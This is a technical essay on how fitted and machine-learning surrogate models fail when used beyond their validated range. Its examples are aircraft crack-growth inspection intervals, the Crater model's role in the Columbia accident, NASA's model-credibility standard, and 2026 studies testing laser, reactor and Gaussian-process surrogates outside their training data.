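The calculation starts with the size of crack that might already be present. Lincoln reports that recent Air Force designs assume an initial flaw of 1.27 mm and must survive two lifetimes of growth from it. Engineers then need a growth law, and the usual one is the Paris law, which *SIFBench* (2025) describes as the link between a crack's stress-intensity factor and its growth:

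da/dN = C(ΔK)ᵐ

Here a is the crack length, N is the number of load cycles, and C and m are constants that engineers measure for each material. The stress-intensity factor K describes how severely a crack concentrates stress at its tip, and ΔK is its range over one cycle. For a crack of length 2a in the middle of a wide sheet, ΔK = Δσ√(πa), where Δσ is the range of stress.

Suppose a fuselage panel goes from zero to 100 MPa and back on every flight. Let m be 3, and let C be 10⁻¹⁰ when lengths are in metres and K is in MPa√m, which is roughly right for aluminium. Adding up the growth from a₁ to a₂ gives the number of flights:

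N = 2(1/√a₁ − 1/√a₂) / [C(Δσ√π)³]

Engineers next find the crack size at which the panel could no longer carry the loads the rule requires, roughly the limit load. If limit load produces a stress of 200 MPa and the sheet tears when K reaches 56 MPa√m, the critical value of a is 25 mm. The crack takes about 78,000 flights to grow from a = 1.27 mm to a = 25 mm.

Inspectors cannot reliably find the crack for most of that time. Engineers set the detectable size from trials of the inspection method, and the Air Force's standard is a 90% chance of detection, stated with 95% confidence. If that size is 6 mm, the crack stays below it for the first 54,400 flights, then takes another 23,700 to reach the critical size. Engineers halve those 23,700 flights to get an inspection interval of about 11,800, which gives inspectors two chances to find the crack.

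### What an error in stress does to the interval

When m is 3, the crack growth rate is proportional to the cube of the stress. If the true stress is 10% above the prediction, the crack grows 1.1³ = 1.33 times as fast, so the time available falls by 25%. If the true stress is 26% above the prediction, the crack grows twice as fast (1.26³ = 2.00), which uses up the factor of two.

This makes the prediction look better than it is, because a model that underestimates the stress in normal flight will usually underestimate it at limit load too, and the panel then fails at a smaller crack size. In the example, a 26% error reduces the critical size from 25 to about 16 mm. The table shows both effects, with the interval fixed at 11,800 flights. The last column includes the smaller critical size and assumes that inspections are already under way when the crack starts, and that each inspection has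 an independent 90% chance of finding the crack once it exceeds 6 mm.

| True stress above prediction | Flights available, same critical size | Flights available, smaller critical size | Chance that inspectors miss the crack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23,700 | 23,700 | 1% |
| 10% | 17,800 | 16,100 | 7% |
| 18% | 14,400 | 11,900 | 10% |
| 26% | 11,800 | 8,900 | 32% |

An error of about 18% is therefore enough to eliminate the factor of two. At 26%, the crack can grow from detectable to critical without an inspection.

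The first inspection can also be too late. If engineers schedule it at half the calculated 78,000 flights, it happens after 39,000 flights, but with a 26% error in stress, a crack left by manufacture would reach the critical size after about 36,100.

### The order of the loads

The Paris law in this simple form ignores the order in which loads occur. High loads can slow a crack's later growth, as they probably did in de Havilland's cabin test. The same problem arose in a 1962 fatigue test of the US Air Force's KC-135 tanker, in which engineers applied 90% of limit load every 200 flights. According to the National Academies' *Aging of U.S. Air Force Aircraft* (1997), they wanted to mark the crack surfaces so they could read the growth later, but the high loads slowed the cracks and artificially lengthened the wing's life. A more realistic test in 1972 used 62% of limit load. Lincoln reports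 that engineers found 1,060 cracks in that test article, compared with 367 in the earlier one.

A learned crack-growth model fitted to one load history may predict too long a life under another, even if the material and the highest stress in normal flight are the same. Engineers who want to use such a model to set inspection intervals need to test it on load histories they left out of the fit.

### Learned models on withheld cracks, loads and materials

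A surrogate can predict crack length directly, or it can predict the stress-intensity factor, which requires a very fine mesh near the crack tip to simulate. *Predicting Crack Growth and Fatigue Life with Surrogate Models* (2020) proposed using learned models to schedule inspections more precisely for each structure. It tested them on a well-known set of crack measurements from nominally identical aluminium specimens under the same load. Such data are good for showing how crack growth varies between similar specimens, but they include no change in load or material.

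One way to test such a model is to withhold the later part of a crack's growth. In *Accelerating the Measurement of Fatigue Crack Growth*, Wen, Lu and colleagues (2026) fitted a small neural network to the first half of the points on each of ten crack-growth curves and predicted the rest. The curves came from aluminium and titanium specimens, each tested under different conditions. A plain network, which predicted crack length from the number of cycles, missed the later measurements by a wide margin. They varied the amount of training data on four of the curves, and substantial errors remained even with 70% of the points.

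This resembles the parabola fitted to the bending column, because a crack's slow early growth gives little indication of how sharply it will accelerate. In the fuselage example, a crack at 25 mm grows 87 times as much per flight as it did at 1.27 mm. Wen and colleagues improved the predictions by training on the growth between pairs of points instead. Their better version reduced the error by more than half on nine of the ten curves and by over 20% on the tenth.

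The first half of the data points covered 68 to 85% of each test's cycles, so the network extrapolated over only the remaining 15 to 32%. It also predicted further growth of the same crack under the same loading. This is useful for shortening laboratory tests, the stated purpose, but an airline has no earlier measurements of a crack it has not yet found.

*Modelling of automotive steel fatigue lifetime by machine learning method* (2025) covers more varied loads. Its network had 75 hidden units and predicted crack length from the number of cycles, the stress ratio (the lowest stress in a cycle divided by the highest) and the size of an overload. The paper compares predicted with measured crack lengths at stress ratios of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, reports low errors and concludes that the network generalises well. However, a low error at one of these ratios is evidence that the network can handle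 a new ratio only if the network was fitted without data from the ratio being tested.

*Neural Network and Particle Filtering* (2020) included a test on a new load history. Its six training specimens were aluminium joints under a constant load cycle, and one of its two check specimens alternated between that cycle and one with a peak stress about 10% lower. The loads on that check specimen never exceeded those in training, so the test could not show whether the model would predict the slower crack growth that follows an overload. One specimen would also be too few to separate model error from scatter.

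There is better evidence of how a change in load history affects a surrogate's accuracy, though it comes from a model of material deformation rather than crack growth. *Learning Inelastic Homogenization with Memory* (2026) describes networks trained only on loads that rose steadily in fixed proportion to one another. The networks made larger errors on cyclic loads and on loads whose proportions changed than they did on another steady rise.

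The clearest comparison for withheld materials involves plastics reinforced with short glass fibres. *Filter-Coupled Heteroscedastic Gaussian Process Regression for S–N Curve Prediction* describes a surrogate that predicts how many cycles a moulded specimen survives at each stress level. Accuracy is measured by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always using the average. The surrogate scored 0.649 when each moulding condition was withheld in turn. According to the paper, earlier fatigue models for composites often score between 0.85 and 0.99 when the training and test data share points from the same curve. In some reports, the score falls to 0.1 or below when whole specimens or conditions are withheld.

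Small test sets can make a result look more certain than it is. *Dynamic Ensemble Learning with Transfer Learning for Fatigue Performance Prediction* reports an R² of 0.81 and an average error of 8.5% for the fatigue life of only five unseen nickel alloy samples. The best competing model scored 0.72, which is inside the paper's 95% interval for R² of 0.69 to 0.91, although the paper says the lower end of that interval is well above the competing model's score.

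Neither Wen and colleagues nor *Neural Network and Particle Filtering* tested a network on overloads absent from its training data. *Machine Learning for Structural Steels*, a review, rightly warns that extrapolation beyond the crack growth covered by experiments is not a validated prediction of remaining life.

### Does inspection make surrogate error tolerable?

There is a reasonable case that this approach can tolerate prediction errors. Inspectors look at the actual aircraft, so a wrong prediction need not cause an accident if they find the crack in time. The factor of two also leaves room for some error. Lincoln reports that random variation in crack growth and residual strength does not appear to greatly affect the calculated risk of failure, so Air Force analysts use their best estimate of the average.

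However, that finding concerns variation between aircraft, and a surrogate that underestimates the stress in a joint does so for every aircraft with that joint. The same prediction also sets the inspection interval, so if the crack grows faster than predicted, the inspections will be too infrequent. Inspections may not reveal the error, because few aircraft contain a flaw as large as the assumed one. An airline could go years with an interval that is far too long and find nothing wrong.

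Inspection also depends on knowing where to look. When the Air Force ordered fatigue tests of the B-47 after the 1958 accidents, Boeing's test aircraft failed at a place in the fuselage that nobody had identified as critical. If a surrogate had missed a stress concentration there, inspectors would have had no reason to check that spot, and shorter inspection intervals elsewhere would not have helped.

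The Air Force tested the F-111 in a way that relied less on predicting where cracks were. It loaded each aircraft to limit load at −40°C, because cold steel is more brittle and breaks at a smaller crack size. If the structure survived, the tested parts had no crack of that size or larger. The aircraft could then fly safely at normal temperatures for a calculated time, and the Air Force repeated the test after about 1,500 flight hours. Eleven major failures occurred in these tests, from defects that could have destroyed an aircraft in flight.

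Some dangerous cracks are too small for ordinary inspections to find reliably. On the KC-135, a 1 mm crack in one of about 20 fastener holes could reduce the wing's strength to well below limit load if a neighbouring section of skin broke. Such a crack is smaller than the 1.27 mm flaw the Air Force assumes at the start of a crack-growth calculation.

The KC-135 is also an example of how extrapolation can fail even when it is based on real cracks. Engineers took apart six wings and used the cracks they found to estimate that the fail-safe protection would begin to degrade at about 11,000 flight hours. They later found that other wings with only 8,000 to 10,000 hours had more widespread damage than the first six. The recommendation was then changed to replacing the lower wing surface between 8,000 and 9,000 hours.

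An inspection interval can become unsafe when the aircraft's use changes, even if the original prediction was good. The Air Force's training command changed how it flew the T-38 jet trainer without telling the maintenance engineers, so the inspection intervals stayed the same, and a structural failure followed. A change in use can also take a surrogate outside its training range, which is one reason to monitor it in service.

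Engineers need relatively little evidence to use a surrogate for finding extra places to inspect or shortening an interval, since a false alarm wastes only time and money. To lengthen an interval, they need much stronger evidence. They would need measured crack growth in that material and type of joint, under load histories like those in service, and a limit on how much the surrogate underestimates the stress. In the fuselage example, an underestimate of only 18% would use up the factor of two.

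## The Crater model and the loss of Columbia

In January 2003, engineers had about two weeks to judge whether a piece of foam had damaged the Space Shuttle Columbia badly enough to endanger its return. No camera had a clear view of the impact, so they used Crater, a formula for estimating damage to the Shuttle's heat-resistant tiles.

The foam had come off the external fuel tank 81.7 seconds after launch on 16 January and struck the left wing. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the foam made a hole in the wing's leading edge. When Columbia re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, very hot air entered the hole and melted the aluminium structure inside. The orbiter broke up 16 minutes before its scheduled landing, killing all seven people on board.

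Crater was an empirical formula with only a few inputs, simple enough to evaluate on a pocket calculator. The case is still relevant to any fitted model, including a neural network, because engineers had calibrated Crater against impact tests and then used it on an impact far larger than any of them. Crater was easier to examine than most fitted models because its behaviour outside the tests can be read directly from the equation.

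### The equation

Crater predicts p, the depth to which a projectile penetrates a tile:

p = 0.0195 × (L/d)^0.45 × d × ρₚ^0.27 × (V − V*)^(2/3) / (Sₜ^(1/4) × ρₜ^(1/6))

The constant 0.0195 comes from experiment. The table explains the other terms and gives the effect of doubling each one while the rest stay the same.

| Term | Meaning | Change in predicted depth if doubled |
|---|---|---|
| d | Diameter or thickness of the projectile | +100% |
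| L/d | Length of the projectile divided by d | +37% |
| ρₚ | Density of the projectile | +21% |
| V − V* | Speed into the tile, minus the speed needed to break its coating | +59% |
| Sₜ | Compressive strength of the tile | −16% |
| ρₜ | Density of the tile | −11% |

V is the component of the velocity perpendicular to the surface. Foam that hits at 750 feet per second (229 m/s) and at 20 degrees to the surface has a V of about 257 feet per second.

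The Crater equation began in 1966 as a way to estimate the pits that micrometeoroids would make in Apollo spacecraft. Engineers adapted it for Shuttle tiles between 1979 and 1985. They compared it with ice tests from 1978 and foam tests from 1979 and 1999, all of which used small projectiles and single tiles, not groups of tiles as installed on the Shuttle. Nobody tested larger debris, because nobody believed it could hit the orbiter. Before Columbia's last flight, engineers normally used Crater on launch day to decide whether small debris, usually ice on the tank, posed a threat.

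### Inside some limits and far outside others

Boeing's analysts worked through the weekend after launch. They made two estimates of the foam's size from the film, 20 × 20 × 2 inches and 20 × 16 × 6 inches. The engineer who ran Crater was certified to use it but had used it only twice before, and he had reservations about applying it to this piece of foam. He did not consult the more experienced engineers in California, who had handed over responsibility for the analysis that month.

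The Columbia Accident Investigation Board later compared Crater's test conditions and input limits with the values for Columbia. The Board's figures assume a block of 20 × 10 × 6 inches.

| Quantity | Tests or validated limits | Columbia analysis | Within limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | Up to 3 cubic inches | 1,200 cubic inches | No |
| Block dimensions | Up to 3 × 1 × 1 inches | 20 × 10 × 6 inches | No |
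| Diameter or thickness, d | 0.4 to 2.0 inches | 6 inches | No |
| Tile material | LI-900 | LI-900 and LI-2200 | Only LI-900 |
| Length divided by d | 1 to 20 | 3.3 | Yes |
| Foam density | 1 to 3 pounds per cubic foot | 2.4 pounds per cubic foot | Yes |
| Speed | Up to 810 feet per second | About 700 feet per second | Yes |

The foam was outside Crater's limits mainly because of its size. Its thickness was three times the upper limit, and its volume was 400 times that of the largest test projectile. Its speed, density and ratio of length to diameter were all within their limits.

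Checking each input separately could have missed how far the slab was from the test data. If d is the thickness, as in the board's figures, the thinner of Boeing's two estimates gives a d of 2 inches and an L/d of 10. Both values are within the limits, yet the slab's volume is 800 cubic inches, about 270 times that of the largest test projectile. The limits also allowed larger projectiles than the listed tests covered. At a diameter of 2 inches, even the shortest cylinder allowed has a volume of 6.3 cubic inches, more than twice the largest volume tested.

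The equation also relies on a strong assumption about how depth increases with size. All else being equal, going from a 3 × 1 × 1 inch block to the 20 × 10 × 6 inch one multiplies the predicted depth by about 6.3. The tests could not show whether that was right for an object with 400 times the volume.

### Why the engineers discounted the prediction

Crater predicted damage deeper than the tile was thick. Taken literally, this meant that the foam had exposed the aluminium under the tiles and that the wing might burn through during re-entry.

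The Debris Assessment Team, the group of NASA and contractor engineers who studied the strike, did not accept Crater's prediction. The board gives two reasons. Crater had predicted deeper damage than occurred in tests with small projectiles, so engineers regarded it as conservative. The equation also ignored the dense lower layer of each tile, which is much stronger than the fragile material above it. The team concluded that the damage would be less severe than predicted and assumed that the foam had not penetrated to the orbiter's skin.

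The first reason depends on a property that engineers had measured inside the validated range also holding outside it. The tests showed that S − y was positive, where S is the predicted depth and y the real one. But this overprediction is an error, and like any other error it can change with the inputs. The team also needed to know how large it was. If a formula predicts a depth of 1.3 tile thicknesses, the tile survives only if the formula overpredicts by more than 30% for that impact.

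Crater's conservatism can disappear as projectiles get larger. For projectiles of the same shape, Crater makes penetration depth proportional to the diameter d. Suppose that the real depth grows slightly faster, as d^1.25, and that Crater overpredicts it by 50% when d is 1 inch. With other inputs unchanged, Crater would underpredict the depth once d exceeded about 5 inches.

| Thickness, d | Predicted depth divided by real depth |
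|---|---|
| 0.5 inches | 1.78 |
| 1 inch | 1.50 |
| 2 inches | 1.26 |
| 6 inches | 0.96 |

The formula would be conservative in every test up to 2 inches but would underpredict the damage at 6 inches. The exponent of 1.25 is invented, but tests on small projectiles could not have ruled out a similar exponent for large ones. Engineers could have looked for a warning sign by plotting the ratio of predicted to measured depth against projectile size. If the ratio falls as size increases, conservative predictions in the tests are a poor reason to expect conservative predictions for larger projectiles. Engineers could also have fitted the formula to the smallest projectiles and tested it on the largest, a simple version of the withheld-regime tests that some developers of surrogates now run.

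The second reason is better, because the dense layer was a real feature of the tile and did not depend on the size of the projectiles in the tests. But the team could not infer from the layer's existence how much shallower the damage would be. With Crater's exponents, doubling the tile's strength and density throughout would reduce the predicted depth by only 25%. The real layer may have reduced it more, but the team would have needed a test with large pieces of foam to find out.

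Crater's precision was unknown outside its validated limits, so its alarming prediction was not reliable evidence of a burn-through. The engineers' mistake was to adjust that prediction and then treat it as reassuring, even though its accuracy was still unknown. The accident did not settle whether Crater was right about the tiles, because the fatal hole was in a different material.

### From ice to foam on the leading edge

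The front edge of the wing consisted of panels of reinforced carbon-carbon, a hard composite that withstands higher temperatures than the tiles used elsewhere. Engineers had a separate formula for these panels, similar to Crater. They had checked this formula in 1984 with cylinders of ice 0.875 inches across and 3.75 inches long. It was meant to help designers choose a panel thickness that would withstand ice, which was then considered the only realistic threat.

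Using this formula, the team estimated that an impact at more than 15 degrees would penetrate a panel. A separate analysis of the foam's possible paths identified 15 strike regions and angles. Twelve involved tiles and only one involved the leading edge, at an angle of 21 degrees.

So the second formula also indicated danger in the one case where it applied. The team argued that foam would do less damage than ice because it is less dense, and concluded that foam would not penetrate at angles up to 21 degrees. The board calls this a "qualitative extrapolation" supported by engineering judgment. Some engineers were uncomfortable with it, but nobody analyzed the leading edge further.

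A rough calculation would have supported the team's judgment. Ice is about 24 times as dense as this foam. If the leading-edge formula had used the same exponents as Crater, replacing ice with foam of the same size and speed would have reduced the predicted damage by more than half. Increasing the angle from 15 to 21 degrees raises the speed into the panel by 38%, which would have increased the predicted damage by only about a quarter (ignoring the threshold speed V*). Because the team's judgment was wrong, this result is a good reason not to trust such a calculation here.

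Although the foam was less dense than the test ice, the pieces were much larger and heavier. At ordinary densities, one of the ice cylinders weighed about 0.075 pounds (34 g), while a 1,200 cubic inch block of foam weighed about 1.67 pounds (0.76 kg), some 22 times as much. Tiles and carbon panels are also damaged differently. A tile crumbles where it is hit, so penetration depth is a natural way to describe the damage. Walker (2003), in *Impact Modeling*, a technical appendix to the board's report, explains that the shape of the carbon panels and the way they deform do not lead to a similarly simple theory. The velocity into the panel creates stresses over the whole area of contact, and the resulting load can break the panel. A large, low-density block that spreads its impact over a wide area may therefore be dangerous in a way that tests with a small, dense cylinder would not reveal.

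### The foam tests

After the accident, the board had foam fired at real leading-edge panels. Warwick reported in FlightGlobal that a 1.67-pound (0.76 kg) piece hit a panel at 777 feet per second (237 m/s) on 7 July 2003. It made a hole about 16 inches (400 mm) square, which surprised the testers. An earlier test had only cracked a panel.

The tests are strong evidence that foam could break the leading edge, which the team had judged it would not do. They are weaker evidence about the exact damage to Columbia. James Hallock, a member of the board, told reporters that the real hole was probably 6 to 10 inches wide, according to Spaceflight Now. With a larger hole, Columbia would probably have broken up before reaching Texas. One test produced a crack and another a large hole, which is also a reason not to expect a single penetration formula to describe these panels well.

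The board found that the panels resisted impacts much better than their design specifications required, according to the findings reproduced by Spaceflight Now. That margin did not show whether the panels could survive this foam strike. The board also found that NASA's tools, including Crater, were inadequate for assessing damage from debris impacts before launch, after launch or in orbit.

The board found a similar extrapolation in another part of the Shuttle. Engineers had certified the bolt catchers, which contain debris when the boosters separate, by extending an analysis of catchers that were similar but not identical. They had not tested the flight hardware.

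### What the board blamed besides the model

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board gave as much weight to NASA's history, budgets and culture as to the physical cause. Its account of the flight also suggests that Crater influenced managers less than its later fame implies. On 17 January, before any analysis of the strike had started, Shuttle managers said that it was not a safety problem. The reasons recorded in one log entry for that afternoon were the toughness of the carbon panels and an analysis that supported a safe re-entry even if debris had penetrated one.

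Looking at the wing was the most direct way to reduce the uncertainty. Engineers who had studied the launch film wanted pictures of Columbia in orbit, and their chairman asked a Shuttle manager to explore getting them from the military. This was the first of three separate requests by NASA engineers or managers. The board also counted at least eight missed opportunities to discover the damage. In one, Rodney Rocha, NASA's chief engineer for the heat protection system, emailed to ask whether the crew would inspect the wing and never received an answer. Managers eventually declined to request the images.

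The Debris Assessment Team also wanted pictures, to find exactly where the debris had hit, which Crater could not determine. The location became critical once the team had decided that the tiles were probably damaged but not penetrated, because some areas, such as the seals around the landing gear doors, were more vulnerable than others.

The team's place in the organisation made it harder to press the point. NASA's procedures called for a "Tiger Team", with defined responsibilities and a clear link to management, but nobody gave the group that status. The Mission Management Team, which was supposed to meet every day, met only five times during the flight. At its meeting on 21 January, its chair, Linda Ham, said there was not much anyone could do about the foam during the mission. She was more concerned with whether NASA had been right to keep flying after foam came off on earlier missions.

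Managers also relied on a respected tile expert who played down the threat but was not an expert on the carbon panels. Nobody fully explained to the managers the assumptions and uncertainty in the team's leading-edge analysis. A better formula would have helped, but they would still have needed to be told how uncertain the result was.

### How the accident led to a NASA standard

The accident led NASA to create a standard for this kind of problem, NASA-STD-7009, mainly through a later review of how the accident board's findings applied across the agency. The foreword to the current version, NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024), traces the standard to an action in the review's 2004 report, *A Renewed Commitment to Excellence*. NASA also considered related findings in the board's own report when writing the standard. It issued an interim version in 2006 and the first full one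 in 2008.

The standard applies to all types of models, but it is compulsory only when a NASA programme or office requires it. To decide how strictly to follow it, managers first rate how serious a wrong decision could be and how much the decision depends on the model. If a wrong decision could kill someone and the model has at least a moderate influence on it, the model is a clear candidate for every requirement. A model used to judge whether Columbia could re-enter safely would easily have qualified.

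Several requirements address what went wrong in January 2003. Engineers must record the domain of validation, the region of inputs where the model agrees acceptably with reality or another suitable reference. If they use the model outside it, they must attach a warning to the results, identifying the limit, how far they exceeded it and the likely consequences. For Crater, they would have had to report a thickness three times the limit. Analysts must also report the uncertainty in a result, or say clearly that they have no estimate, and give the qualifications of the people who produced the result. NASA recommends, but does not require, that they report dissenting opinions.

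The rule on warnings still allows extrapolation. Anyone warning honestly about Crater would have had to say that the consequences of exceeding its limits were unknown, but managers could have accepted the result anyway.

### The credibility assessment

The 2024 version splits the single credibility assessment into two. The first covers the model itself and has five factors: the quality and origin of its data, verification (whether engineers implemented the model correctly), validation, technical review, and management of its development. The second covers a particular set of results and has six factors: how well the use suits the model, the quality of the inputs, uncertainty, sensitivity to small changes in the inputs, technical review, and management of the work.

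Assessors rate each factor from 0 to 4. The table summarises the levels for the two factors that matter most for extrapolation. The domain of verification is the region of inputs where the model's calculations are correct and precise enough.

| Level | Validation of the model | Suitability for the proposed use |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Agrees with the real system in its operating environment, over its full range of operation | Inside the domain of validation and nearly identical to earlier uses |
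| 3 | Agrees on all important outputs in a representative environment, over much of the range | Inside the domain of verification, with minor differences from earlier uses |
| 2 | Agrees on some important outputs with a representative system, at points within the range | Inside the model's operating limits, with moderate differences from earlier uses |
| 1 | The concept behind the model is sound | Right type of model, but a first use or very different from earlier ones |
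| 0 | Insufficient evidence | Insufficient evidence |

Crater might have earned a 2 for validation against small debris, since the tests used real foam and ice but only single tiles. Its use on Columbia would have earned a 1 at most. Rating development and use separately prevents a good development record from hiding an unsuitable use. NASA also advises against combining the ratings, because a single score could hide the low one.

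NASA sets no minimum level for any factor. Each programme chooses its own thresholds and reports any shortfall to the people making the decision. This is sensible for a standard that covers everything from fuel tanks to telescopes, but the ratings only help people make a decision and don't establish whether the evidence is good enough.

The test for agreement is also fairly weak. At a minimum, the uncertainty interval around the model's result has to overlap the one around the reference data, so a model with a wide interval can pass more easily than a precise one. This matters for surrogates because the reference may be a more detailed simulation. Suppose that measurements put a stress at 97 to 103 MPa, a simulation gives 102 to 108 MPa and a surrogate gives 107 to 113 MPa. The simulation's interval overlaps both of the others, but the surrogate's does not overlap that of the measurements.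 A programme can prevent this by setting stricter criteria or by comparing the surrogate directly with experiment.

NASA's handbook to the standard (2026) subjects machine-learning surrogates used for critical decisions to the same credibility and risk evaluations as other models. Validation data must be independent of the training data, and developers should show, where applicable, that the training data include both normal and abnormal conditions. They should also check for coincidental patterns and for data so clean that the model cannot handle noisy inputs from a real system.

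The handbook also confirms that a surrogate inherits the limitations of the simulation it imitates. A neural network fitted to Crater's predictions for large pieces of foam could have matched them almost perfectly in a held-out test, but the evidence from real impacts would still have covered only pieces up to 3 cubic inches.

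## Surrogates tested on purpose beyond their training range

When a surrogate approximates a simulator, engineers can deliberately test it beyond its training range by running the simulator on the same inputs and comparing the results. This costs much less than a physical test such as firing a large piece of foam at a Shuttle wing panel, which nobody did until after Columbia was lost.

Three relevant studies from 2026 cover a laser, a chemical reactor and interstellar gas. One of them provides a test beyond the training range but doesn't report that anyone ran it. None is a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that something is safe enough for a stated use. All three compare the surrogate with a simulator, so they measure the difference between those two (S − M), not the gap between the simulator and reality.

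### A laser surrogate past 500 nanometres

A semiconductor laser is a stack of thin crystal layers, some of which form a waveguide that confines the light. In *Machine Learning Surrogate Model for Accelerating InGaAs/GaAs Quantum Well Laser Design*, Verrinder and Markham (2026) fitted a neural network to 3,499 simulations of these stacks. Twelve inputs described the layers, and the total thickness of the waveguide ranged from 20 to 500 nm. On 750 held-out designs, R² was above 0.91 for all six outputs, including the internal loss of light and the threshold current at which the laser switches on.

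They then increased the waveguide thickness in one good design from 80 nm to 1,000 nm, keeping the other layers the same. The surrogate and the simulator diverged once the thickness passed 500 nm. For internal loss, the surrogate immediately got the direction of the trend wrong, so it failed a much weaker requirement than predicting the size of the change.

The sweep varied only one input from one starting design, so it can't show how often a trend reverses or whether other inputs are safer to extend beyond their training range.

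A second check was within the training range but may matter more to designers. Verrinder and Markham used the surrogate to search a million designs for low threshold current and low loss, then simulated the 37 with the best trade-offs. The average error in threshold current was 3.4%, compared with 1.9% on the held-out designs, and the largest was 26.5%. The predictions were too low on average, by 2.2% for threshold current and 3.1% for loss, which made the designs look better than they were.

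Verrinder and Markham suggest that these designs probably lie near the edge of the training range, where there are fewer examples. The search itself probably contributed, because picking the lowest of a million predictions tends to select designs that the surrogate underestimates. A search for the lightest panel with an acceptable predicted stress would tend to do the same, and underestimating stress is dangerous.

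### A reactor surrogate trained on equations

One proposed remedy for poor extrapolation is physics-informed training, which penalises a network for violating the equations that its predictions must satisfy, rather than for differing from known results as ordinary training does. It can therefore work without any simulated examples.

Fernández-García, Modestino and Maldonado (2026), in *Physics-Informed Neural Networks as Fast Surrogate Models for Electrochemical Flow Reactors*, trained a network in this way. It predicts the concentration C of a dissolved substance as liquid flows between two electrodes. At each training step, they drew random positions, times and operating conditions, and calculated how far the network's output was from satisfying

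∂C/∂t + v ∂C/∂x − w ∂C/∂y − D(∂²C/∂x² + ∂²C/∂y²) = 0

where v is the flow velocity, w describes the drift caused by the electric field, and D is the diffusivity. The left-hand side is the residual, which is zero for an exact solution. Training reduced the average squared residual, along with similar penalties for the starting state, the inlet, the outlet and the two electrodes.

Inside the training range, the network differed from a conventional solver by about 1% on average. Training took 2.2 hours, and each prediction saves about 6.8 seconds, so the surrogate starts to save time overall after roughly 1,100 runs.

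To test extrapolation, Fernández-García and colleagues raised one operating condition at a time above its training maximum and kept the other four inside their training ranges. They increased the distance above the maximum in stages, up to twice the width of the training range. The table shows the results for the widest interval, with 1,000 random cases per condition.

| Condition | Training range | Upper end of test | Average error, relative to inside the range |
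|---|---|---|---|
| Overpotential | 0 to 0.3 V | 0.9 V | 27.7 times |
| Velocity scale | 0 to 0.5 m/s | 1.5 m/s | 2.34 times |
| Diffusivity | 1 to 10 × 10⁻⁹ m²/s | 28 × 10⁻⁹ m²/s | 2.34 times |
| Inlet concentration | 100 to 1,500 mol/m³ | 4,300 mol/m³ | 1.31 times |
| Temperature | 273 to 500 K | 954 K | 1.16 times |

The overpotential is the extra voltage that drives the reaction, and the reaction rate depends on it exponentially. At 300 K, raising it from 0.3 to 0.9 V multiplies the rate by about 110,000 if the concentration at the electrode stays the same. A 27.7-fold increase in the original 1% error would bring it to nearly 28%. This is an average over an interval that starts at the edge of the training range, so the error at 0.9 V was probably larger.

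The temperature result is less reassuring than it looks. In this model, temperature matters only through the ratio of overpotential to temperature, so a reactor at 800 K and 0.2 V behaves exactly like one at 400 K and 0.1 V, which is inside the training range. The test took one of the network's inputs far outside its training range but hardly changed the reactor's behaviour.

The error also rose to 3.15 times its usual level within the training range, when all five conditions were close to their limits at once. This increase was larger than in the extrapolation tests for any condition except overpotential.

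The equations are just as valid at 0.9 V as at 0.3 V, but the network was penalised for breaking them only inside the training range, and nothing controlled its output elsewhere. Physics-informed training makes the problem easier to fix, because engineers can draw training conditions from a wider region without running new simulations. They can also calculate the residual at a new condition and treat a large value as a warning. But a small residual is evidence only that the network has nearly solved its equations. Here the equations and the conventional solver both assume a uniform electric field and follow a single substance, so comparing the network with the solver could not reveal an error in either simplification.

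### What common surrogates do far from their data

Far from its training data, a surrogate's output depends mostly on its mathematical form. Many neural networks use rectified linear units, which output zero for a negative input and leave a positive input unchanged. In any direction, the output of such a network is a series of straight pieces with a finite number of kinks, so it continues as a straight line after the last kink. The laser and reactor networks use a smooth version of this unit, so their output also approaches a straight line but can curve before then.

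A Gaussian process, the type of surrogate that Tootchi and Du used to estimate failure probabilities, behaves differently. It relies on a kernel, a formula for how closely the outputs at two inputs should be related. A common choice is

k = s² exp(−d²/2ℓ²)

where d is the distance between the inputs, ℓ is the distance over which the relationship fades, and s is the standard deviation that the model assumes before it sees any data. This kernel is stationary, meaning that it depends only on the distance between the inputs and not on where they are. Far from the data k approaches zero, so the training results no longer influence the prediction. The best estimate returns to the value assumed beforehand, often the average of the training results, and the standard deviation returns to s.

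The bowed column shows both kinds of behaviour. The engineer again has exact results at load ratios of 0, 0.25 and 0.5. One surrogate joins them with straight lines, as a small network could. The other is a Gaussian process with ℓ = 0.25, a starting value equal to the average of the three results, and s fitted to them.

| Load ratio r | True multiplier | Straight lines | Gaussian process | Its 95% interval |
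|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.67 | 1.73 | 1.78 | 1.66 to 1.90 |
| 0.6 | 2.50 | 2.27 | 2.07 | 1.80 to 2.33 |
| 0.8 | 5.00 | 2.80 | 1.83 | 1.07 to 2.59 |
| 0.9 | 10.00 | 3.07 | 1.67 | 0.81 to 2.54 |

Between 0.6 and 0.9, the true multiplier quadruples while the Gaussian process's estimate falls. The interval around that estimate rightly becomes more than three times as wide, but it still ends far below the true value. The width can't keep growing because it depends on s, which came from results that varied only between 1 and 2.

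Extending a trend in a straight line can work beyond the training range. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) fitted surrogates to simulations of buildings with glazing areas of up to 25% and tested them at 40%, where the average heating load was 25.4 kWh/m². Neural networks continued the trend and predicted 24.5, while a Gaussian process turned back towards its average and predicted 21.9. Surrogates made of decision trees, which give a constant output beyond their last data point, predicted 22.8, the same as at 25% glazing. The networks did best because the heating load happened to keep rising at a similar rate. If the buildings had behaved like the column near buckling, all three would have been badly wrong.

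### Why the members of an ensemble can agree and be wrong

A Gaussian process calculates its uncertainty from the distance to the data. A deep ensemble measures disagreement instead. Engineers train several networks of the same design from different random starting values, then use the average of their predictions as the best estimate. For M networks with predictions f₁ to f_M, the average and variance are

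μ = (f₁ + … + f_M)/M

σ² = [(f₁ − μ)² + … + (f_M − μ)²]/M

The networks should agree where the data determine the answer and may differ elsewhere. But if each prediction is the true value plus a shared error b and an individual error, b shifts μ and every prediction by the same amount. It therefore cancels out of the difference between each prediction and μ and has no effect on σ. Networks with the same design and training data can easily share an error, for example by all continuing a trend in a straight line when the real one bends.

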